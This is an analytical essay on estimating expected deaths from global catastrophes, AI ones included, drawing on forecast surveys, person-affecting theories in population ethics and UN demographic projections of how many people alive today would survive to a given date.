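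In both sets of answers, α is below 1 between the first two thresholds, which contradicts the idea that smaller disasters account for most of the expected deaths. The superforecasters' curve then drops sharply at the highest death tolls. In a world of eight billion people, their 0.01% chance of extinction contributes 800,000 expected deaths, while engineered pandemics that kill more than a tenth of the population but leave survivors contribute at least 6.3 million.

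The steep power law does even worse for AI. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Even a thousand events with 50 deaths each would kill only 50,000 people. The same panel's 5% chance of more than 800 million deaths by 2050, if progress is rapid, means at least 40 million expected deaths, and the 1% chance in the slow scenario means at least 8 million. Events between those sizes might also add many expected deaths, but the panel's question does not cover them separately.

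A two-peaked distribution of deaths fits the 2008 survey well, since the survey's median chance of AI killing a billion people equalled its median chance of extinction. It fits the newer forecasts less well. The tournament's experts expected three quarters of AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Two peaks could still fit that forecast if only a few million people survived. The Metaculus answers are harder to reconcile because they imply that 70% of AI catastrophes would kill between a tenth and 95% of humanity, a range that a two-peaked distribution would leave nearly empty.

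The forecasts may look like neither shape because they combine several kinds of disaster. A forecaster asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity could be thinking of a terrorist's virus, a nuclear war or a takeover. Some members of the expert panel thought AI was so involved in other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Deaths from attacks and wars could follow a falling curve while deaths from takeovers have two peaks. In that case, a 25% chance of extinction would be too high for an AI-assisted pandemic and too low for a hostile takeover, so each would need its own ratio.

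### What a 10% threshold leaves unknown

In a population of eight billion, a disaster that killed 700 million people would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament or the expert panel. Neither would one that starved a billion people over thirty years, since both surveys only count deaths within five years. Disasters that kill 11% and 99% of people fall into the same category. The AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, so the expected toll depends on how many people would die in the 9% of cases where a catastrophe falls short of extinction.

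| Deaths in AI catastrophes with survivors | Average share killed in those cases | Expected deaths, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Barely over the threshold | 10% | 310 million |
| A power law through the two forecasts | 30% | 460 million |
| Half of humanity | 50% | 600 million |
| Nearly everyone | Close to 100% | 960 million |

The highest figure is about three times the lowest, although every row is consistent with both forecasts. By comparison, a further 10% chance of an AI disaster that killed 5% of people, which is below the threshold, would add 40 million expected deaths. Asking forecasters for the chance that AI kills more than half of humanity would therefore probably narrow the estimate more than asking them another question about extinction.

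## Whose deaths count: presentism, necessitarianism and actualism

Two analysts who agree on every probability and every mortality share can still report very different death counts if they disagree about whose deaths to include. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500 to give. A malaria charity would use the money to save a child, who would live another 70 years. A nuclear-risk organization would use it to raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival leads to a hundred quadrillion good lives, the increase is worth ten lives, or 700 years, and the nuclear donation looks ten times as good. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the nuclear donation is worth less than a millionth of one life.

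Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the larger figure, because nearly all of those lives belong to people who may never exist. In MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the philosopher Nick Beckstead describes such views as dividing possible people into "extra" people and everyone else. Causing extra people to exist with good lives is then either not good at all or less good than helping the others. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis, follows the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius in considering four ways to decide who is extra. Three of them give different answers to the question of whose deaths to count:

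- *Presentism*: only people who exist at the time of the choice count.
- *Necessitarianism*: only people who will exist whichever option is chosen count.
- *Actualism*: only people who exist at some time in the actual history of the world count.

### One catastrophe and three people

Suppose that a catastrophe in 2050 will kill everyone unless a government pays now for a program that prevents it. Rosa is 30 today. Omar will be born in 2030. Lina will be born in 2060, but only if the catastrophe is prevented. Each of them would live happily to 80 without the catastrophe, so Rosa would lose 26 years of life to it and Omar would lose 60. Lina would not die in it, because she would never exist. Assume for now that Omar's parents will have him whatever the government does.

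A presentist counts only Rosa, since Omar and Lina do not exist yet. A necessitarian also counts Omar, who will be born either way, but not Lina, whose existence depends on the program. An actualist counts Rosa and Omar, and counts Lina only if the government actually prevents the catastrophe.

If prevention were free, Rosa's interests alone would justify it on all three views. The views can conflict once the money has another use. Suppose five other people alive today have a fatal disease, and the same budget would buy treatment that gives each of them 20 more years, all before 2050. The numbers are invented, and the example includes only these eight people.

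| View | Who counts, besides the five patients | Years gained by prevention | Years gained by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Rosa | 26 | 100 |
| Necessitarianism | Rosa and Omar | 86 | 100 |
| Actualism, if the government pays for treatment | Rosa and Omar | 86 | 100 |
| Actualism, if the government prevents the catastrophe | Rosa, Omar and Lina | 166 | 100 |

Counting Omar's death more than triples the value of prevention, although it adds only one death to the total. This is because he would be 20 when the catastrophe struck and would have most of his life ahead of him.

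### Presentism

Presentism is appealingly simple because the people it includes already exist. They can be hurt, can object to being hurt, and can be counted in a census. The child with malaria in Thornley's example already exists, and many people would give that as a reason to help the child first.

In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about how to compare outcomes with different populations, Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism. In her main objection, she compares two possible futures with the same number of people, all born after today. Everyone has a blissful life in one future and a hellish life in the other. A presentist who gives no weight to any of these people has to call the two futures equally good.

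A presentist could reply by counting future people's bad lives but not their good ones, a view Thornley calls asymmetric. This gives the right answer about hell, but the objection returns if the worse future contains lives that are barely worth living instead of hellish ones. Nobody in that future has a bad life, so the presentist again counts it as no worse than bliss. A presentist could also reply that people alive today care about their descendants, so a dismal future would be bad for them too. But then a child's suffering in 2100 matters only to the extent that it worries someone in 2026.

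It also seems strange that a person's importance should depend on when they were born. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, compares date of birth to race, sex and nationality, and argues that being born in 2960 instead of 1960 does not change the moral value of someone's well-being. Accepting this means counting whoever does exist in 2960, but it does not require wanting more people to exist.

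A presentist's answers also change as time passes. Suppose that in 2050 a dormant virus will kill only people under 21, and that destroying it would cost $1 million today or $1 billion in 2035. None of the people it would kill exist today, so a presentist refuses to spend the million. By 2035 millions of them exist, so the same presentist pays the billion, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between.

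The presentist might answer that new people bring new obligations, much as a promise creates a duty. That explains why the duty begins in 2035, but not why it would be reasonable to let the price rise a thousandfold while waiting for a duty everyone could foresee.

For catastrophes that threaten people of all ages, the effect is the opposite. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that if only people who exist now count, achieving the same reduction in risk ten years from now does less good, because some of those people will have died and those born since count for little. Presentism therefore favors work on near-term dangers.

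### Necessitarianism

Parfit's *Rights, interests, and possible people* (1976) distinguishes future people, who will exist whatever we choose, from possible people, who will exist only if we choose in a certain way. Necessitarianism uses this distinction to determine who counts. Peter Singer discusses it sympathetically in *Practical Ethics* as "the prior existence view", without strongly advocating it. According to Greaves, David Heyd defended it explicitly in 1992.

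The best argument for necessitarianism is that it captures two common judgments. Most people think it would be wrong to bury a bomb that will kill a child in 2050, even though the child is not born yet. Most people also think that a couple who decide against having a child have wronged nobody. A necessitarian can agree with both, because the first child will exist whether or not anyone buries the bomb, while the couple's child will exist only if they choose to have it.

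Whether somebody exists "whichever option is chosen" depends on what the options are. Greaves illustrates this problem with a choice among three outcomes. The table shows these outcomes and adds invented levels of well-being.

| Outcome | Person X | Person Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | Never exists |

Y does not exist in C, so a necessitarian choosing among all three outcomes ignores Y and ranks A above B, because A is one point better for X. If C becomes unavailable, both people exist in every remaining outcome, so both count. B is then better, with a total of 100 to A's 61. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether C is available, even if nobody intends to choose C.

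The same thing could happen to Omar. If the government were also considering a plan under which his parents never meet, there would be an option in which he never exists. His death in 2050 would then no longer count in the comparison, even if the government had no interest in that plan.

Some philosophers accept this dependence and think it may be a virtue. They point to the impossibility theorems of population ethics, which prove that various sets of very plausible principles are inconsistent. They read the theorems as assuming that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on what else is available, so dropping that assumption might leave room for an adequate theory. This is a fair reason to keep looking for one, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that Omar's death stops mattering when a civil servant adds alternatives to a memo.

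A natural repair is *comparativism*, which compares options two at a time and counts whoever exists in both. With only two options, it gives the same answers as necessitarianism. But *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius 2009) shows that the simplest form of comparativism can rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose there are three equally large groups, x, y and z. Outcome A contains x and y, B contains y and z, and C contains z and x. The y-people are better off in B than in A, the z-people are better off in C than in B, and the x-people are better off in A than in C. Each pair of outcomes shares only one group, so B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. A necessitarian who considers all three outcomes together avoids the circle, but only because no group exists in all three, so nobody counts.

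### Narrow and wide versions

So far, we have assumed that Omar's parents have the same child whatever the government does. Real policies would probably change which child they have. A child comes from one egg and one sperm, and if the parents had conceived at a different moment, a different sperm would probably have reached the egg. *Persons in Prospect* gives the example of people in the twenty-second century who lack resources because of today's waste. Those particular people would not have been conceived if everyone had turned down the thermostat and showered less.

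A program large enough to prevent a global catastrophe would move researchers between cities, cancel some projects and get heavy news coverage. These changes would alter other people's schedules, including when they conceive children. After some years, probably few of the children conceived would be ones who would have existed without the program. Suppose, then, that Omar's parents have Omar if the government does nothing and a girl, Amal, if it pays for the program.

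A *narrow* necessitarian counts a person only if that same individual exists in both outcomes. Omar exists only without the program and Amal only with it, so neither counts. That leaves Rosa, so prevention is worth 26 years instead of 86. Applied to the whole world, this view is close to presentism. It counts people alive today and children conceived before the policy affects their parents, but almost no one conceived later.

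That result conflicts with how Lewis understands the view. He writes that planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does person-affecting harm, and that the view would count everyone who dies in a catastrophe a hundred years away. But digging the hole would change a few people's days, and after a thousand years everyone alive would owe their existence to the digging. On the narrow view, burying the bomb would therefore harm none of them.

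Lewis's reading works if we compare outcomes with and without the explosion, rather than with and without the burial. If we hold history fixed until the last minute before the bomb goes off, everyone alive at that moment exists whether or not it explodes. This comparison is right for an official who can still cut the wire in 2050, but not for a donor in 2026, whose grant changes both the chance of a catastrophe and who would die in it.

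A *wide* view also supports Lewis's reading for the donor. Thornley explains that such views match people across outcomes, first pairing each person with themselves and then pairing some different people with each other. For example, suppose we can create either Healthy, whose life would have a value of 100, or Unhealthy, whose life would have a value of 1. A narrow view permits either choice, because each child exists in only one outcome. A wide view treats the two as counterparts and requires us to create Healthy.

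In the 2050 example, a wide necessitarian pairs Omar with Amal and compares a life of 20 years with one of 80. The 60 lost years count again, and Lina has nobody left to pair with, so she remains extra. The same method works for a whole population as long as more people live in total when the government prevents the catastrophe, because every victim then has a counterpart in that outcome. A wide necessitarian can therefore count everyone alive in 2050.

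Pairing has problems too. On the usual person-affecting assumption, being created is not better for Healthy than never existing. Creating Healthy is not better for Unhealthy either, so a wide view requires a choice that is better for nobody. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. And nothing about Omar explains why his counterpart should be Amal instead of Lina. Which counterpart he has makes no difference here, because both would live to 80, but it could if their lives differed.

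The narrow view has worse implications. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, imagines a country choosing an energy policy that makes present people slightly better off but leaves waste that makes future people miserable. A different policy would produce different future people with very good lives. If people who exist in only one outcome don't count, the small present benefit decides the choice, and the country should choose the first policy. An asymmetric view avoids this by counting the misery, but it still favors the first policy if the waste leaves people with lives barely worth living. Anyone who wants to use necessitarianism for long-term policy has good reason to prefer the wide version.

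(Parfit used the word differently. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, calls a principle wide if it treats being caused to exist with a worthwhile life as a benefit. On a principle like that, Lina's life counts too.)

### Actualism

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that morality should respect the interests of future people, but only of those who will actually exist. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) quotes his reason: "We recognize no present unactualized possibilities." Omar is a future person, but he is as real a part of the world's history as Rosa, while a child who is never conceived is not part of it.

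*Axiological actualism* (Parsons 2002) states the principle that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good for the people who actually exist. This removes the arbitrary importance of birth dates. It is also meant to explain why a happy child whom nobody conceives has no complaint, because no such child exists.

But who actually exists depends partly on what people choose. Hare (2007) argues in *Voices from another world* that this leads to absurd results. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer uses two simple choices to explain how.

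In one case, we can create Joy, who would certainly be happy, or create nobody. *Strong actualism* is Hare's name for the version of actualism that judges every option by the interests of the people who in fact exist. On this view, whether we were obliged to create Joy depends on whether we do. If we create her, doing so was obligatory, because it was better for Joy and worse for no one. If we do not, both options were permissible, because no actual person had anything at stake. Spencer is content with this dependence, under which nobody who leaves Joy uncreated ever does wrong.

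In the other case, we can create Misery, whose life would be miserable, or create nobody. If we create her, we act wrongly. If we refrain, strong actualism implies that creating her would have been permissible, since no actual person would have suffered. That seems clearly false, because the reason for refraining was that she would have suffered.

Under Spencer's remedy, *stable actualism*, an option can be permissible if someone chooses it and impermissible otherwise, as with leaving Joy uncreated. The view rules out the reverse, where an option is permissible only if nobody chooses it, as with creating Misery. Hare also considers *weak actualism*, which judges each option by the people who would exist if it were chosen. Gustafsson notes that this view violates compelling principles in the logic of obligation and permission.

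Gustafsson adds a problem about choices made in sequence. A planner can stop now, in which case only Alice ever exists, with a well-being of 2. Or the planner can continue and then choose between two outcomes. In one, Alice has 1 and a new person, Bob, has 7. In the other, Alice has 3 and Bob never exists.

If the planner reached the second choice, an actualist who adds up well-being would create Bob, because Bob would then count, and 1 for Alice plus 7 for Bob is more than 3 for Alice alone. The planner foresees this at the start and stops, since only Alice is then actual and 2 is better for her than 1. But if the planner had continued and then not created Bob, Alice would still have been the only person in the world and would have had 3 instead of 2. Planners could avoid this result by following the best complete plan without asking whether they will stick to it, but Gustafsson finds a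 related failure even then.

The 2050 example has the milder problem that Spencer accepts. If the government pays for treatment, Lina never exists and treatment was better, by 100 years to 86. If it prevents the catastrophe, Lina exists and prevention was better, by 166 to 100. Whichever option the government chooses turns out to be right, so the comparison doesn't help an official decide beforehand.

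Differences in who is conceived also affect actualism. Suppose again that paying for the program means Amal is born instead of Omar. If the government does nothing, Omar is actual and dies at 20. But he would not have existed if the government had paid, so the program would not have given him another 60 years. A narrow actualist therefore can't cite his death as a reason for the program, though a wide actualist can, by treating Amal as his counterpart. Thornley classifies Hare's own proposal as a wide form of actualism.

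### A future death and a missing birth

Someone can deny that creating happy people is good and still count Omar's death in full. His death is a loss for him because he lives 20 years when he could have lived 80. If Lina never exists, that is not a loss for her in the same way, because she has no shorter life to compare with a longer one.

Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* uses the example of Eve, who would have 60 happy years if somebody pressed a button. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, and there can be no "ghostly" complaints from people who never exist. Omar does have a complaint, because by 2050 he is a person with plans and the catastrophe ends them. He has this complaint even though he had not been born when the government made its choice in 2026.

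The distinction also separates the deaths extinction would cause from the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. In that case, though, others will live on after them. Many people think the deaths are not the only terrible thing about extinction, but we can count the deaths without settling how much else would be lost. A count of everyone alive in 2050 is the same whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another fifty years or another billion.

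People who deny that creating happy people is good cannot claim, though, that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Greaves explains why, using an argument from John Broome. Suppose that adding a person with a well-being of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a well-being of 100. Then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good, although the second is plainly better for the added person. Defenders need some other account, such as that worlds with different populations are often not comparable.

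The usual argument for leaving out missing births is that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. If existing were better for Lina, never existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no Lina for it to be worse for. Arrhenius points out that the same reasoning implies that a life of torment cannot be worse for someone than never existing, which many people who use the argument do not want to accept. An analyst who leaves out happy lives that never start but counts miserable ones that do therefore needs another reason for treating them differently.

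Giving missing births no weight also has implications that are hard to accept. Thornley describes a case in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life regardless, but there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of a scratched finger. On some person-affecting views, scratching the finger is wrong, because it hurts an existing person and helps nobody who will exist anyway. More permissive views allow the scratch but don't require it.

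On an intermediate view, which Arrhenius calls *soft comparativism*, everyone's well-being counts, but the well-being of people who exist in both outcomes counts for more. In the original example, where Omar exists either way, suppose each year of Lina's life has a weight w between 0 and 1. Prevention is then worth 86 + 80w years, which exceeds the 100 years from treatment when w is above 0.175. An analyst who gave Lina's years a fifth of the usual weight would therefore choose prevention. Arrhenius thinks that one version of soft comparativism has problems but seems to have an advantage over impersonal theories, which give everyone's well-being the same weight. When estimating deaths, it helps to keep the 86 and the 80w separate, because only the 86 comes from people who would otherwise die in the catastrophe.

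### Thornley's fission problem

Person-affecting views owe much of their appeal to avoiding unwelcome conclusions, such as that we must create new happy people instead of helping those who suffer now. Thornley argues that this advantage is mostly an illusion, using a thought experiment adapted from Parfit in which one person divides into two (*fission*).

Surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue uninterrupted into each. The numbers measure the well-being in each stretch of life.

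| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose a person-affecting view classifies both Lefty and Righty as extra people. Then only Anna's own number counts in the usual way, and strict versions of the view require no split, because 80 is more than 70. But Split A looks much better for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would go on to have a wonderful life as Lefty. It is hard to see how that success could become a failure because Righty survived too. So a view concerned with what is good for people would forbid an option that is better for the only person who counts and excellent for everyone else.

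Perhaps Lefty and Righty should each count for half. That gives the right result for Split A, but not for Split C, which would be worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 to Anna, less than the 80 she gets unsplit. Thornley argues that Split C is nevertheless better for Anna than not splitting. An operation that gave Anna 10 and Lefty 90, with no Righty, would be worth 100 to her, which is more than 80. Adding Righty with a mildly good life worth 10 should not make her worse off. Split C is better still, because it gives Lefty and Righty 60 each, which is a larger total than 90 and 10, and more evenly divided.

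The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty fully, as people who are not extra. But then every problem about creating people also applies to splitting them. If enough barely worthwhile lives add up to more value than one wonderful life, everyone with a wonderful life should be split into many copies with barely worthwhile lives. We could also be obliged to make a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering.

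The same goes for sacrifices on behalf of the far future. Suppose people reproduced by splitting every 70 years, and the eight billion alive now could give up nearly everything good in their lives for a small chance of a future with a hundred quadrillion wonderful lives. A chance of about 8 in 100 million (eight billion divided by a hundred quadrillion) would be enough to require the sacrifice. (Thornley gives 8 in 10 million, but the inputs imply the smaller figure.) A total utilitarian reaches the same demanding conclusion about ordinary future people, and avoiding that conclusion was supposed to be a reason to prefer a person-affecting view.

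A defender can answer that splitting is different because it benefits the original person. The far-future copies would continue the lives of the people who made the sacrifice, so in a sense those people would be gambling for their own benefit. Thornley replies that this makes little difference, because most of what seems wrong is the enormous sacrifice and the tiny chance of success, but admits having no further argument for this. The reply is stronger when the people who lose out are not the ones who benefit. For example, if a happy copy of Anna takes priority over a stranger in pain, Anna's gain is little comfort to the stranger.

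One could also blame the adding up of well-being, or the willingness to gamble on tiny chances, instead of the person-affecting view. Thornley accepts that changing those rules would help, but points out that an impersonal view could make the same changes and avoid the same problems, so the person-affecting view would still have no advantage.

Someone might also distrust intuitions about an operation that nobody has undergone, which is a reason not to treat the argument as decisive. But the thought experiment is still relevant to ordinary cases, because presentism, necessitarianism and actualism all require a sharp line between a new person and the continuation of an old one, and Anna's case suggests that the line may not be sharp.

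The argument weakens the case for leaving out Lina much more than the case for counting Rosa and Omar. If Thornley is right, we have less reason to ignore lives that never start, and a death toll misses more of what a catastrophe would destroy. Rosa and Omar still die in 2050, and an impersonal view counts them both.

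## How many people alive today would still be alive at the time

Anyone who counts only people alive today, as a presentist does, must exclude those who will die of other causes before the catastrophe. Based on United Nations projections, about 3% of people alive in 2026 will have died by 2030, and about half by 2075.

### Following each age group forward

The calculation needs the number of people of each age and the chance that someone of that age lives until the catastrophe:

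**Cohort survival after t years = sum over ages of (people now aged a × chance of living from a to a + t) ÷ people alive now**

The chances of survival come from a *life table*, which lists the share of newborns who reach each age. Suppose 83% of newborns reach 62 and 71% reach 72. A 62-year-old's chance of living another ten years is then 0.71 ÷ 0.83, or 86%. The world has 380 million people aged 60 to 64, so about 325 million of them would still be alive in 2036. Repeating this for every age group and adding up the survivors gives the total.

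A life table based on this year's death rates would underestimate the number of survivors over several decades, because death rates are falling. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. It is still the latest edition. Our World in Data's *Population & Demography* gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next one and lists only one change since 2024, to the figures for Togo.

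For dates up to 2050, we can estimate how many people alive today will still be alive without using a life table. Everyone under 24 in mid-2050 will have been born after mid-2026, and everyone else is already alive. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives the UN's projection of 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050. About 0.13 billion of them will be 24, so the other 3.12 billion are not yet born. Subtracting those 3.12 billion from a projected world population of 9.66 billion leaves 6.54 billion people who are alive now.

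| Mid-year | World population (billions) | Today's people still alive (billions) | Share of today's people | Share of the world at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.30 | 8.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 2030 | 8.57 | 8.05 | 97% | 94% |
| 2036 | 8.95 | 7.66 | 92% | 86% |
| 2050 | 9.66 | 6.54 | 79% | 68% |
| 2075 | 10.24 | 4.1 | 49% | 40% |
| 2100 | 10.18 | 1.35 | 16% | 13% |

The world totals for 2026, 2050 and 2100 are UN figures listed in Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100*. Everything else in the table is derived. The totals for 2030 and 2036 are calculated by assuming that annual growth falls steadily from 0.83% in 2026 to 0.5% in 2046. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives both rates. The total for 2075 lies between the UN's figures for 2070 and 2084. The numbers of survivors in 2030 and 2036 are calculated by the same subtraction as the number in 2050.

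The figure for 2075 is rougher. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, reports a projection that 20.7% of the world will be 65 or older in 2074. That is about 2.1 billion people, all of them already born. The other survivors will be between 49 and 64, from the 2.13 billion people who are now 15 or younger. If 91% of those live that long, they add 1.9 billion. Using 85% or 95% instead changes the share of today's people still alive only slightly, to 47% or 50%.

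An estimate for 2100 requires the full calculation. The population figures below come from Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. The survival shares are assumptions, chosen to be roughly consistent with rising life expectancy.

| Age in 2026 | People (millions) | Age in 2100 | Assumed share alive | Survivors (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642 | 74–78 | 75% | 482 |
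| 5–9 | 668 | 79–83 | 60% | 401 |
| 10–14 | 689 | 84–88 | 40% | 276 |
| 15–19 | 666 | 89–93 | 22% | 147 |
| 20–24 | 629 | 94–98 | 7% | 44 |
| 25–29 | 605 | 99–103 | 1% | 6 |

About 1.35 billion people alive today would still be alive in 2100. Pew Research Center reports that about 2.4 billion people will be 65 or older that year, but roughly 1.05 billion of them would be between 65 and 73, and so have not been born yet. That is 117 million for each year of age, which fits the UN's projection of 129 million children for each year of age under 5 in 2030, if nine in ten of them live that long. Campbell calculated in *Who Survives to 2098?* that about 15% of people now alive in the United States would still be alive in 75 years.

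Future birth rates have almost no effect on these survival figures. The UN projects 6.99 billion people in 2100 in its low-fertility scenario and 14.40 billion in its high-fertility scenario, but in both, the survivors from today's population come from the same 8.30 billion people. Counting only people alive today therefore avoids one of the largest uncertainties in counting everyone alive at the time.

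Using eight billion for any date is wrong whether an analyst counts only people alive today or everyone alive at the time. For a catastrophe in 2050, eight billion is 22% more than the number of people alive today who would still be living, and 17% less than the world population.

### Two published shortcuts

Shulman and Thornley estimate that 6.45% of Americans alive now will die in other ways within ten years. This looks too low, because the world figure above is about 8% and Americans are older than the world average. They compared the number of Americans in 2025 with the projected number aged 10 or older in 2035. The 2035 number includes immigrants who arrive in between, so the comparison undercounts deaths by one for each immigrant. If there are 10 million such immigrants, the true figure is a little over 9%. The correction hardly affects their main result, since it lowers the average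 American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe this decade from about 0.96% to 0.93%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a larger error in the other direction. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that everyone faces the same risk of death every year until superintelligence arrives. This implies that about one person in 40 dies each year, so 22% of people alive today would be dead in ten years. But he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population per year.

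| Year | Alive on UN projections | Alive with a constant risk of 1 in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 97% | 90% |
| 2036 | 92% | 78% |
| 2050 | 79% | 55% |
| 2075 | 49% | 29% |
| 2100 | 16% | 16% |

Assuming a constant risk of death can give the right average remaining lifespan but put the deaths at the wrong times. Children would die at the same rate as old people, so an average of 40 years would require some very long lives to offset the early deaths. About 440 million of the two billion people now under 15 would die by 2036, while 8% of today's population, including 8% of today's 70-year-olds, would still be alive in 2126. Real deaths are increasingly concentrated in old age. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at 80 or over, compared with 17% in 1995.

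Part of the gap comes from Bostrom's estimate that people have 40 years left to live on average. He subtracts the median age, 31, from life expectancy at birth and rounds down. But people who have reached 31 can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth, and death rates are likely to keep falling. The UN-based figures imply about 47 more years per person. Even with 47 years, a constant death rate would mean 19% of people die in the first decade, more than twice the realistic share.

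Bostrom uses the constant risk to simplify a model of AI timing and does not offer it as a demographic forecast. It would be a poor choice for estimating how many people alive today a catastrophe in the 2030s or 2040s would kill.

### Survivors are older

The people still alive at a later date will also have fewer years left to live. To find out how many, one can add up the share of people alive today who would still be alive in each year after the date of the catastrophe if it did not happen.

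If everyone had died in mid-2026, 8.30 billion people would have lost an average of about 47.5 years each, or 394 billion life-years in total. If extinction happened in 2050 instead, only 6.54 billion of those people would still be alive to die in it, and they would lose an average of about 33 years each, or about 215 billion life-years in total. The later date reduces the deaths among people alive today by 21% and the life-years lost by 45%.

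| Date of extinction | Deaths in today's cohort, compared with extinction in 2026 | Life-years lost, compared with extinction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 97% | 92% |
| 2036 | 92% | 80% |
| 2050 | 79% | 55% |
| 2075 | 49% | 20% |
| 2100 | 16% | 3% |

A model with a constant risk of death leaves out this second effect. A person who survives to 2075 can still expect another 40 years, the same as in 2026, because the model's risk of death does not rise with age.

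A reader of the comparison that produced the $375 figure objected that it ignored that people alive today will age and die over the century, which makes the estimate too favorable if only existing people count. If the risk is the same in every year of the century, the average share of people alive today who would still be alive when a catastrophe happens is their average remaining life divided by 100 years, or about 48%. The number of deaths prevented therefore falls by about half. The corresponding share for life-years is about 30%.

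Another reader replied that the same problem affects some charities. Mosquito nets mainly save children under five, and by the end of 2031 every child that young will have been born after today. Donors' money usually buys nets within a year or two, so the problem is small for a donation made now. It is much larger for a student who plans to spend four years on a degree before donating. A presentist who discounts AI safety for this reason should apply the same discount to nets bought later.

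### When the catastrophe might come

The correction depends on when dangerous AI arrives, and forecasts of that date have been changing. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. About 69% of people alive today would still be alive in that year. They also mention that forecasters had recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. On two of four AI benchmarks, results in June 2022 fell outside the 90% range that forecasters had given ten months earlier.

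More recent forecasts place much of the danger far sooner. In September 2026, Christiano gave a 15% chance of an irreversible loss of control within three years. In that time, the world population would still be nearly the same group as the people alive today, and ignoring ordinary deaths would overstate the toll by about 1%.

Under rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave median forecasts of a 1% risk by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A tenth of the risk therefore falls before 2030, four tenths between 2030 and 2050, and half after 2050. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, the average share of people alive today who would still be alive is about 98%, 89% and 48% in the three periods. Weighted by the risk in each period, the overall average is about 70%. The slow-progress forecasts are much lower at every date but divide the risk among the periods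 in almost the same proportions, so they give nearly the same average.

| When the catastrophe comes | Average share of today's cohort still alive | Average share of their life-years still to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 99% | 97% |
| Within 10 years | 96% | 90% |
| Spread as in the expert panel's forecasts | About 70% | About 50% |
| Equally likely in any year of the next century | 48% | 30% |

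The experts gave no dates between 2050 and 2100, so the panel's row depends heavily on how the risk after 2050 is spread over those years. If all of it fell in the 2050s, the average share alive would be 82% instead of 70%.

With the panel's dates, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 5.8 billion of the people alive today on average, and about 9.6 billion people in all. Counting everyone instead of only people alive today therefore makes the toll about 1.7 times as large. For someone who shares Christiano's worry about the next three years, this choice makes almost no difference.

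### A major medical advance

Better medicine would keep more of the people alive today alive at every later date. If death rates at all ages were half what the UN projects, starting now, each person's chance of surviving to a given date would become the square root of what it was. A child with a 60% chance of living to 2100 would then have a 77% chance. Across the age groups above, the number of survivors in 2100 would rise from 1.35 billion to about two billion, or a quarter of today's people. The gain is modest because halving the death rate of a very old person adds only a few years to their life.

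Bostrom considers a much larger advance, in which rejuvenation treatments hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. If everyone received such treatments in 2036, around 88% of people alive today would still be alive in 2100. A constant risk of death would then describe mortality well, and each person would have an average of about 1,400 years left. Because survivors would no longer grow frail, people alive today would lose about 95% as many life-years from extinction in 2100 as from extinction in 2026, instead of 3%.

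These treatments should change an estimate only if they arrive before the catastrophe. If they need superintelligence, and the first superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, they arrive too late to affect who is alive when it happens, so the ordinary survival figures apply. They matter for catastrophes that come decades after AI has transformed medicine, such as a war or a takeover by a later generation of systems.

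## Whether an average death toll can stand for the range of outcomes

Bostrom also asks how large a risk of death would be worth taking to get rejuvenation treatments. His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with launching it at once. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, they have 1,400, and if it fails, everyone dies immediately. Where x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

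**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. Replacing the 40 with the UN-based figure of 47 years barely changes the limit.

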